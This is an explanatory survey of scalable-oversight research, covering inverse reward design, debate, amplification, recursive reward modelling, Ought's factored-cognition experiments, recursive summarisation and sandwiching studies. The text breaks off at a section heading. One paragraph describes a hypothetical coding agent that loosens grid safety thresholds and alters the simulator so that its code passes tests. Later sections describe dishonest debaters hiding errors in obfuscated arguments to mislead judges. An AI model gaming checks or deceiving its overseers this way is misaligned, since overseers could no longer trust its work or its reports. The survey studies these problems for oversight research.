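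They tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a ten-by-ten grid where a robot had to approach some objects and avoid others. After 20 questions about one setting, they tested the program on 100 new settings. A single large menu did best on the first question, but small menus led to lower regret after as few as five questions, even when the program chose them at random. Choosing informative questions improved the results further and often identified the true reward function.

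Simulated designers answered all the questions. Their errors followed the same formula, with the same value of β, that the program used to interpret their answers, which is about as favourable a test as possible. They were also as accurate with large menus as with small ones, an assumption that Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

The questions would not have kept the robot away from lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training setting. If that setting has no lava, the value a reward function gives to lava does not affect the behaviour it produces there. The designer has to see a setting that contains lava.

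*Assisted Robust Reward Design*, a 2021 paper, addresses this by generating new settings in which the current reward function is likely to fail and asking the designer to write a function for them. Robotics experts confirmed that the settings it found led to undesirable behaviour. However, the method needs a realistic collection of possible settings to search, and it will not find lava if nobody has included it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions to the designer with risk-averse planning, so the robot can still be careful about whatever the questions missed.

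### Little use since 2025

Researchers appear to have made little use of inverse reward design since 2025, and no published work seems to apply it to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) is similar in that it infers a range of reward functions that a language model might be optimizing and measures how uncertain the inference is. But it infers them from preferences between pairs of outputs rather than from a written objective.

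The amount of computation required may be one reason. The model of the designer requires an estimate of how the system would have behaved under each objective the designer might have written. In a small grid, this means solving a planning problem for each objective, but for a language model it could mean a training run for each, unless somebody found a way to predict the result with less computation.

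Recent work with language models has concentrated on producing reward functions. *RDA* (2026) defines the task as finding a function that makes an agent follow a given instruction, whereas inverse reward design starts from a function and looks for the intention behind it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses "IRD" for iterative reward design, a language model writes several functions, trains an agent on each and revises the best. In one example with eight functions, the best agent succeeded at its task 89 per cent of the time and the worst never did. A preliminary study with two human participants found that these functions can lead to high scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. Automating the writing therefore hasn't removed the problem that inverse reward design was meant to solve. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) says that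 human experts still commonly work by trial and error.

The most similar recent method keeps the worst-case planning but drops the model of the designer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward function has a correlation of r with the written one in the situations that some trusted reference agent visits. They train a new agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that satisfies this condition. If r is 1, the agent relies completely on the written function, and as r falls it stays closer to the reference agent's behaviour. The condition doesn't limit how bad the true reward might be in situations the reference agent never visits, so the new agent has reason to avoid them, as the robot avoided lava. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than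 an earlier one that also penalised departures from the reference agent. Somebody still has to choose r, although the right value depends on the unknown true reward function.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that any fixed objective of this kind could be safe for a very capable system. They also treat a written reward function as limited information about what the designer wants. Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer could forbid either change once she knew about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

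Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a function that scores only outcomes would need to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences to be safe. A robot that scores each path by its average or worst value is still maximising a fixed function of outcomes, so under the same conditions the result would also cover inverse reward design. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, except within groups of equally good outcomes. This is a strong assumption, since a robot that learned to avoid lava could reasonably guess that Alice would want it to avoid a furnace. They leave most forms of such generalisation to later work, and suggest limiting the system's capabilities or having it keep learning people's preferences while it operates.

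## How these schemes differ from debate

Suppose a city wants an AI system to tell it whether a tram line or a busway would serve people better. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling could each train such a system, and each would require somebody to answer smaller questions, such as what the tram line would cost. The methods differ mainly in who answers these questions and what that party stands to gain.

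### The same question in three methods

In a debate, one system argues for the tram line and the other for the busway. If the busway's advocate claims that the tram line will go over budget, the tram's advocate has to reply, and the judge might hear only about construction costs.

In amplification, a person asks one copy of the current model what the tram line would cost and another which neighbourhoods each design would serve, then weighs the replies.

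In recursive reward modelling, an agent recommends one of the designs, and the person scores the recommendation with help from assistants trained earlier. One assistant might check the cost estimates.

| | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the smaller questions | The debaters | The person | The person, when deciding what to check |
| Who answers them | The debaters | Independent copies of the model | Assistants trained earlier |
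| What training favours | Winning the verdict | Matching the conclusion of the person with helpers | A high score for the agent, and useful reports from the assistants |
| What the person sees | One line of argument | Replies to their own questions | A finished recommendation and the assistants' reports |

Christiano and colleagues consider the independence of the copies the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate. In debate, the tram's advocate is defending an answer to the main question, so it has a reason to give a low estimate of the cost, and the judge relies on its opponent to expose this. In amplification, a copy asked only for the cost has no such reason, but if it makes an honest mistake, nobody gains by pointing it out, and the person has to think of checking the figure. Recursive reward modelling is closer to debate in this respect, since the agent gains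 if the person overlooks a fault in its recommendation.

Amplification and debate can each borrow from the other. In amplification, the model that asks subquestions ordinarily learns from human examples. Irving and colleagues point out that it could instead be trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would give amplification an adversary. Debate can gain some independence through cross-examination, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses against ambiguous statements. The program saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to the debate since then. If a debater calls the tram line "affordable", the opponent can ask the copy what the word meant, so the debater can't choose a meaning later to suit its case.

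Debate also needs less help from people to find the right questions. Suppose a city has 64 possible routes and a person can compare any two. One debater names a route, the other names a better one if it exists, and the person compares them. Amplification would compare the routes in pairs, then compare the winners, and reach the best route after six levels. Irving and colleagues conclude that a short debate is more powerful than shallow amplification, although the advantage disappears if the model that asks the subquestions is trained as an adversary.

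Inverse reinforcement learning would infer which design suits residents better from how they travel now, and inverse reward design from the objective that the city's planners wrote down. Nobody defends an answer or judges an argument in either method, so the result can't be swayed by a misleading argument or improved by a good one.

Christiano and colleagues object that such a system would need to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits. They expect the necessary model of human thinking to be extremely complex. They also argue that data cannot determine which model is right, because nobody observes people's true preferences. Amplification avoids needing this model by having a real person do the thinking, with help.

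### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues compare the methods using complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory it takes to answer them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, an algorithm can feasibly take 100² steps (10,000) but not 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

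| Arrangement | Questions it can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | Those the judge can answer directly | P |
| The judge checks one proposed answer | Those with an answer that is quick to check | NP |
| Debate with a fixed number of statements | Those with a fixed number of alternating claims and objections | A level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Debate whose length grows polynomially with the question | Those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |
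| Amplification whose depth grows polynomially with the question | The same | PSPACE |

PSPACE includes questions that would take a computer exponential time, such as counting the primes in a very long range. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debater has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two numbers have to add up to seven. It says there are four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. The opponent picks the upper half, and the debater has to split that half the same way.

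| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check the additions and whether 9 is prime. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong, so the opponent can trace the error to a single number. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 steps.

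Amplification can count the primes in a range by having one copy of the model count those in the lower half and another count those in the upper half. Each copy can split its half in the same way. Competitive games of polynomial length and recursion of polynomial depth both define PSPACE, so Irving and colleagues expect debate and amplification to have similar power, at least in theory. In recursive reward modelling, each further level of assistants moves the method one level up the polynomial hierarchy.

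These results depend on strong idealisations. The debate result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies its algorithm without mistakes. For amplification to match it, every copy must answer correctly and distillation must lose nothing. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect a practical system to reach all of PSPACE. They take the results as a sign that human supervision need not be what limits an AI system.

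Counting primes also involves no chance, unlike forecasting the number of tram passengers. Suppose that passenger numbers are equally likely to rise or fall each year. A dishonest debater could forecast a rise every year for 30 years. Each rise is plausible, so a judge who checks only one year finds nothing wrong, but the chance of 30 rises in a row is about one in a billion. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such questions.

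### Arguments whose error nobody can find

An opponent with unlimited computing power always knows which half of a false claim is wrong. Real debaters may not know, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both sides knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

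Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can still argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore no factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can only guess which, because reliably telling them apart would let it factor the number. After ten divisions there are 1,024 ranges, nearly all without a factor, and the judge will almost certainly find that the claim about the chosen range is true.

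Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but they also give a more general recipe. Suppose that the tram line will not lose money, and a debater wants to argue that it will. The debater picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, perhaps that fewer people will ride than the city expects. It then makes two claims:

- Fewer people will ride than the city expects.
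- If fewer people ride than the city expects, the line will lose money.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If fewer people ride, the second is false, and otherwise the first is. (As in formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition holds and its consequence does not.) Since nobody knows which claim is false, the debater can support each one with another uncertain statement in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

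The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere. In the physics experiments, some honest arguments contained about 30 claims when less than half of each was written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to decide correctly. An expert may recognise a bad argument from experience but be unable to explain to a lay judge why it is bad. The experiments did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors, so it is unclear how often a better debater would have won.

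Barnes and Christiano think that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a smaller complexity class called MA. This class contains the conclusions for which a debater can write out the entire argument and a judge who may use random sampling can check it in polynomial time. Debate can still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided person, but not if they are also long compared with the computation available in training.

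Barnes and Christiano expect the problem of obfuscated arguments to limit amplification as well. According to a reply in the discussion of their work, the equivalent in amplification is a decomposition with questions that the model cannot answer. For example, a person might ask copies of a model whether RSA-2048 has a factor in each of 1,024 ranges. Each copy would be justified in answering "almost certainly not", and a person who accepted all these replies would wrongly conclude that the number is prime. The copies have no motive to mislead, but the person has divided the question badly and may be unable to tell without following every branch to the end. A similar problem could arise in recursive reward modelling if an assistant could detect that a recommendation was wrong but could not show the user where.

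### Two protocols that try to solve the problem

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater challenges a step as wrong, and people judge only that step. An honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

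The protocol allows for disagreement among people by having the debater predict how they will judge. In a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, the debater might exclude a study and predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. To deal with the lucky tram forecast, the protocol has both sides contribute a random number whenever a step involves chance. The sum determines the outcome, so neither side can choose it.

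The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, provided that small changes in those judgements have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kε, where K is a fixed number. Without this condition, a shift of 0.1 percentage points at each of 1,000 steps could reverse the answer.

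A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With the constants printed in the paper, the disputed step must be judged millions of times even when K is 1, although the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The written argument would also take a lot of work, because the tram's advocate would have to document every assumption behind its forecasts, even the undisputed ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

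*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing an argument step by step, but no longer requires the opponent to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability with its new ones, and the last round compares the estimator's probability with human judgement. The prover earns a reward proportional to the discrepancy, but only if it predicted the direction correctly.

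Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each is 90 per cent likely to be true, but that they cannot all be. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick again, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an error that it cannot locate.

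Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that can do this on average across questions, using little more computation than the prover. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of subclaims, so the prover can split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time. The proof does not give a practical way to build the estimator, because the construction needs the correct answers, so training would have to find one.

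For an honest prover to win, an AI system must be able to answer every subclaim in the prover's argument, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where ρ is a fixed number. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If exactly one is false and nobody knows which, each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails. A majority is more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, somebody would have to overturn a quarter of these favourable studies to change the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

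The value of ρ also affects how many debates training requires. Ignoring constants, an argument with five levels needs about 32 debates to produce a useful training signal if ρ is 2, but about 100,000 if ρ is 10.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it cannot distinguish the correct ones from the false ones. This protects against dishonest provers but makes debate less useful. Mathematical proofs are likely to fail because one wrong step can invalidate them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them separately. A case for the tram line based on surveys, current traffic and many comparable cities might pass, while one that depends on a long chain of funding approvals might not.

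The definition of stability caused an error in the first version of the main theorem. Three of the researchers found and corrected it, and the revised paper is dated July 2026. Neither protocol transfers directly to amplification, because both rely on an opponent. They also don't solve the problem of mistakes that most human judges share.

### Where the methods part

Amplification depends most on people's ability to divide hard questions. Debate leaves the division to the debaters, although people must still be able to judge the final step on its own. Recursive reward modelling requires people to divide only the evaluation, and the inverse methods require no division.

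Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that help from AI systems improves human judgement, but that help can fail differently in each. A skilled advocate may sway a debate judge, while someone combining replies in amplification is more likely to trust an honest mistake. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant may miss a fault in a recommendation that looks good.

Errors may also grow from one level to the next, and the stability condition shows how quickly. In the worst case, if 1 per cent of the lowest-level answers are wrong, 32 per cent could be wrong after five levels when ρ is 2, and all of them could be wrong after two levels when ρ is 10. The same arithmetic applies to a person combining replies in amplification and to a debate.

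The inverse methods depend on whether a learner can separate people's biases from their goals. The other methods do not need to do this, because they learn from what people conclude with help. But if people overestimate how long a bus trip takes, for example, and the help does not correct them, the system learns to give an answer based on that mistake.

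## Can hard questions be divided into parts that people answer separately?

Someone using amplification to choose between a tram line and a busway needs subquestions that others can answer without knowing about the choice. According to what Ought calls the factored cognition hypothesis, hard thinking can generally be done this way. Ought spent several years testing the hypothesis with people.

The hypothesis requires more than ordinary teamwork, because each part must make sense by itself. A person helping to solve a physics problem might not know that the problem is about physics. By contrast, when many people design an electric car together, the engineers working on the battery know that it is for a car.

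### A small gain at every level

The person can divide questions clumsily, because Christiano and colleagues require only that the answers to the subquestions help "at all", and small gains can add up. If each round made the trained model, X, 10 per cent better and distillation lost nothing, X would be about eleven times better after 25 rounds. But progress stops at the first level where a person using copies of X to answer subquestions does no better than X alone.

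The hypothesis is that people who each do only a small task can together answer a question that none of them could answer alone in the time they have. A group's success does not by itself show that a problem can be divided, because one member may have done all the work. For example, a hundred people with a month each can solve anything that one of them could solve in a month.

### Insight that may need one mind

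Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that hard questions can be divided in this way. In an exchange with Christiano on MIRI's website, he imagines copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and then a fresh copy takes over. Yudkowsky asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus.

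Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he thinks nobody could explain this method well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to use it in a design. Christiano's puzzle about writing a textbook on general relativity is similar, but Yudkowsky also uses his example to argue that success could be dangerous.

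The copies could succeed by following instructions that none of them understands, each performing one step of a computer program. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating symbols. If the replies included a restaurant order, the person could not choose a dish they liked. Similarly, well-meaning people who do not understand an algorithm cannot tell whether the group is using it for good or ill. Amplification relies on people's judgement to keep the system aligned, but their judgement would have no effect here.

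Christiano agrees that a system of well-meaning parts can still do harm. He hopes to start with weak agents that are not pursuing anything harmful and to combine them into more capable systems without introducing harmful goals. He also concedes that amplification cannot do better than a person thinking for as long as they like, but he expects that even people who each have only a short time will eventually reach good enough answers. He calls the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and suggests settling it with simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

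Engineering teams are a more familiar example of the objection. The best way to fix a fault in a laser may be to change the software that reads its signal, or to drop a feature that the customer never needed. To notice this, someone has to know about the laser, the software and the customer. Ten people can design such a device together, but they do it by constantly explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps. Defenders of amplification reply that copies of one model would share a goal and could all follow an elaborate method that somebody had to develop only once.

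A person who works alone on a problem for months also divides it into parts and works on them one at a time. However, they remember the earlier parts, so something they noticed in the first week can help in the tenth. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of that memory a short written message can replace.

### Ten minutes each

Ought tried a simple form of division with programmers between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem before. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a problem.

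The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Their answer to another was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand a large program and then look for the mistake.

One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made more progress when an earlier player had separated out a piece that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. This fits the hypothesis, but someone first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test.

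Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person working alone, but it did not compare the two rigorously. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One person might have needed that long even without having to read anyone else's notes. Many of the failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the problems could be divided.

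Amplification also does not have to be efficient. The fairer comparison is with one person who has only ten minutes, and by that standard the four solutions are a modest success. But they may not have come from dividing the problems, because according to a second-hand account, one player would sometimes ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

### One step of an argument at a time

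Unlike a relay, which passes everything along a single line, amplification sends separate questions to separate copies. In 2019, Ought built software for tree-shaped tasks of this kind. It also moved from dividing a task to dividing the evaluation of an expert's work, which is closer to debate and recursive reward modelling.

Ought (2020) published the main results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee acting as an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. Another expert picked quotations that undermined the argument.

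The judges had not read the review, and each assessed one step of an argument without seeing the other steps. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim and estimate how likely it would be if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
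|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, judged separately | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. When asked to choose between true and false, they classified 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Judges who also saw evidence rejected nearly all the false claims, but they rejected more than half of the true ones too. Ought considered rejecting true claims the better kind of error because it cared most about not accepting false ones.

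However, these figures overstate the judges' accuracy. Judges gave very different probabilities for the same step, so the verdicts depended heavily on how Ought combined the probabilities and how high it set the pass mark. Ought chose both after seeing the data, separately for each row of the table, which made even the judges who were guessing appear slightly better than chance. Under two other settings, 59 and 55 per cent of verdicts on arguments with subclaims were correct, and Ought called the method brittle.

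The comparison between the last two rows matters most for amplification, because the method depends on gains from dividing a question repeatedly. Ought said its results did not show whether arguments with subclaims did better than those with quotations alone. Some judges of the longer arguments also saw more text, which should have helped them.

The judges made mistakes because they lacked context from the rest of the review. In one case, an expert falsely claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and supported this with quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats". Those words suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. The other expert could quote only 200 characters in reply, and the evidence was spread over a review that might be 5,000 characters long.

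This problem would remain however careful the judges were. Write x for a whole review and Π(x) for the part a judge sees. If two reviews, x and y, contain the same quotations but differ elsewhere, then

$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(y)$$

and the judge has no basis for treating them differently. If the activists are at school in one review and have graduated in the other, the same verdict must be wrong about one of them. A division works only if the parts that people see contain whatever distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

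Sometimes no short part of a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Ought describes a paragraph about a film in which a woman endures one insult after another until she snaps. Each sentence alone reveals little about the quality of the film, but the whole paragraph leaves a favourable impression. Ought also examined nine false claims that judges had wrongly accepted. In eight of these cases, the judges had failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. Such a gap is hard to notice in a single step of an argument.

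Ought expected better results from larger trees and from rebuttals that could explain a flaw instead of only quoting the review, but it had not yet tested either. It also warned that the results might not apply to other claims, since the same employee wrote each claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited this format. That employee had also read the whole review, so the experiment tested whether people can check a division made by someone who already understands the material. This is easier than dividing a question whose answer nobody knows.

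### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to summarize books, a task that people care about. They worked at OpenAI in a team managed by Leike and Christiano. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, much less than the length of a novel.

A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them one by one. The program then joined a batch of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarised the batch. They repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. Three levels of division were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

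Labellers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model. They judged a summary of a passage by reading the passage, and a higher-level summary by reading the summaries it was based on, so they did not have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

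About 5 per cent of the resulting book summaries were as good as those written by people. As a whole, the summaries were significantly better than those from a model that had only imitated the labellers, and they set a record on BookSum, a standard collection of books with summaries. Another model that read only the summaries answered questions about the books well enough to compete with existing systems. But the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context.

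The imitation-trained model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir, *A Promised Land*, mentions that a woman called Laura has breast cancer but doesn't explain who she is. The detail probably made sense in its original passage. The best summary by the model trained on comparisons is more coherent, but it begins with the 2008 election and lists policies and crises. The best human-written summary starts with Obama's childhood and describes how politics strained his marriage.

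The way the books were divided may explain some of the losses. The program gave the model each passage with summaries of earlier parts for context, but it could not include summaries of later parts. In a detective novel, a casual remark in chapter 2 may become important only in chapter 30. Nothing the model receives with chapter 2 shows that the remark matters, and if the model leaves it out, a labeller who sees only the summaries cannot tell that it is missing.

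Wu and colleagues also noticed that improving one part changes the inputs to the parts that depend on it. Better summaries of passages differed from the ones the next level had been trained on. In practice this seemed to do little harm, because further training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

The experiment shows that people can supervise work on a text they have not read, but it does not show that they can divide hard questions. A program divided the work into parts, each the same kind of task as the whole. To write a report on climate interventions, by contrast, someone would have to think to ask how effective it is to reduce food waste. Wu and colleagues, citing Ought's work, say that how far natural tasks can be decomposed is an open question. They also left out the distillation step, so their model had to work through the whole tree for each new book.

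### Models that divide their own input

Language models can now divide questions without people's help. In 2019, Ought tried this and reported 30 per cent accuracy on a set of complex questions about facts on the web. Later models are much better at it.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to give a model far more text than it can read at once. A program stores the text outside the model, which then writes code to look at parts of it. The model can also send a part, with a question, to another copy of itself, and that copy can do the same. If q is the question and C the text, then in a simple case the model M divides C into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, chooses a question for each, and uses the replies to answer q:

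$$\mathrm{RLM}(q, C) = M\big(q,\ \mathrm{RLM}(q_1, C_1),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{RLM}(q_n, C_n)\big)$$

A piece short enough to read doesn't need to be divided further. The stored text works much like the pointers in Ought's taxonomy, because a copy can pass material on without reading it.

This approach can substantially improve performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5, did better on difficult long-text tests with recursion than GPT-5 did without it, and cost less per question. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), the method also continued to perform well on the OOLONG test with million-token inputs, while models that read everything in one pass got much worse.

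Dividing a question among copies of a language model helps partly because models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it fits within their limit. A model that reads a million tokens at once spreads its attention across all of them, whereas each copy can focus on a short piece. Division therefore helps with questions that are hard because there is too much to read. Yudkowsky's example is hard because it requires an idea that nobody in the group has, and more reading time would not provide it.

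*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a version in which the model opens a separate workspace for each subproblem and returns only the answer. A model that reasons in a single long text can reread all its earlier steps, but this one can read only its current workspace. This removes distractions, but also any earlier details that later turn out to matter. The copies in amplification also see only part of the work, as did Ought's judges.

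Some systems called recursive do not divide problems into parts. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, solves visual puzzles by repeatedly revising its working with the whole puzzle available throughout. With only seven million parameters, it solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test and beat some far larger models. If anything, its success supports the critics' view that it helps to consider a whole problem at once.

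Researchers have also begun to train models to use recursion. *Recursive Language Models* presents a small model trained this way and claims that such models improve quickly with little extra training. This training is meant to make a model better at dividing its input, whereas distillation is meant to produce a model that can give the same answer without dividing anything.

### Whose judgement the answer reflects

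These tests of language models measure whether dividing questions leads to more correct answers. In amplification, dividing them also has to produce answers that reflect human judgement. A person chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies, and those decisions define what counts as a good answer. In a recursive language model, the model makes those decisions.

A bad division matters less when there is an answer key, because it lowers the score. There is no answer key for choosing between a tram line and a busway. If a model leaves out the question of who would lose their bus stop, its answer may be well argued and based on accurate replies, yet differ from the one a person would have reached by asking that question. We can't tell from higher scores on long documents how often this would happen.

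Ought's experiment with film reviews is more relevant, since it compared the combined verdicts of people who each saw a part with the verdict of someone who had read everything. The verdicts agreed only moderately, even at the most favourable settings. Wu and colleagues' labellers could judge each part of a book, but most of the final summaries were still worse than those written by humans.

Division may also make it easier to check how a system reached its answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a reader who doubts a fact in a book summary can trace it down through the tree of summaries to the original passage. But this works only if the system uses the answers to the parts. A model that is given the cost of a tram line may ignore it. One could test for this by changing the cost and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

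Ought later built a research assistant called Elicit, which it describes as an implementation of factored cognition. It says Elicit is based on supervising the process of reasoning instead of the outcome, and claims that this is better for alignment in the long run. Any such advantage depends on keeping the intermediate steps. Iterated amplification discards them during distillation, so a person who doubts one of X's answers has no tree of sub-questions to search for the mistake.

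## Does AI help make people better judges, and do errors grow with repetition?

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all depend on people judging better with an AI system's help than without it. Since 2022, researchers have tested single rounds of such help with people. They know less about what happens over many rounds, when each model learns from judgements that an earlier model helped people make.

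### Novices between a model and the experts

To test whether help works, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but somebody else can, so that they can score the judge. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts, who score the results at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training would have to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, even though its training data includes debunked studies and social media posts as well as a great deal of good research.

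In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but could not retrain it. One group of five answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school, university and professional subjects. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and 100 without it.

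| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, though not as well as experts. They learned to trust the model on historical facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

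These results come from only four people in each group. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who scored so well alone (84 and 89 per cent) that the model had little to add. That is reasonable in a test of help for novices, but it removes the people the help was least likely to benefit. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which nobody could supply for a real question about transit policy. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, more than their accuracy did, and they sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

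*Confirmation bias* (2025), a later attempt to build on this result, reports two studies on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. Overall, the groups that received the help under test did no better than the comparison groups. One reason may be that the model was already very accurate, so participants had few mistakes to catch and could introduce new ones. Experts also judged many of the AI-written research guidelines in the second study to be unhelpful. The 2022 gains may therefore depend on a model that knows a lot but reasons badly enough for an ordinary person to correct it.

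Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want a piece of software but can't fully specify it or check the code. Experts then judge how close the result comes to what the person wanted.

### Critics that point out flaws

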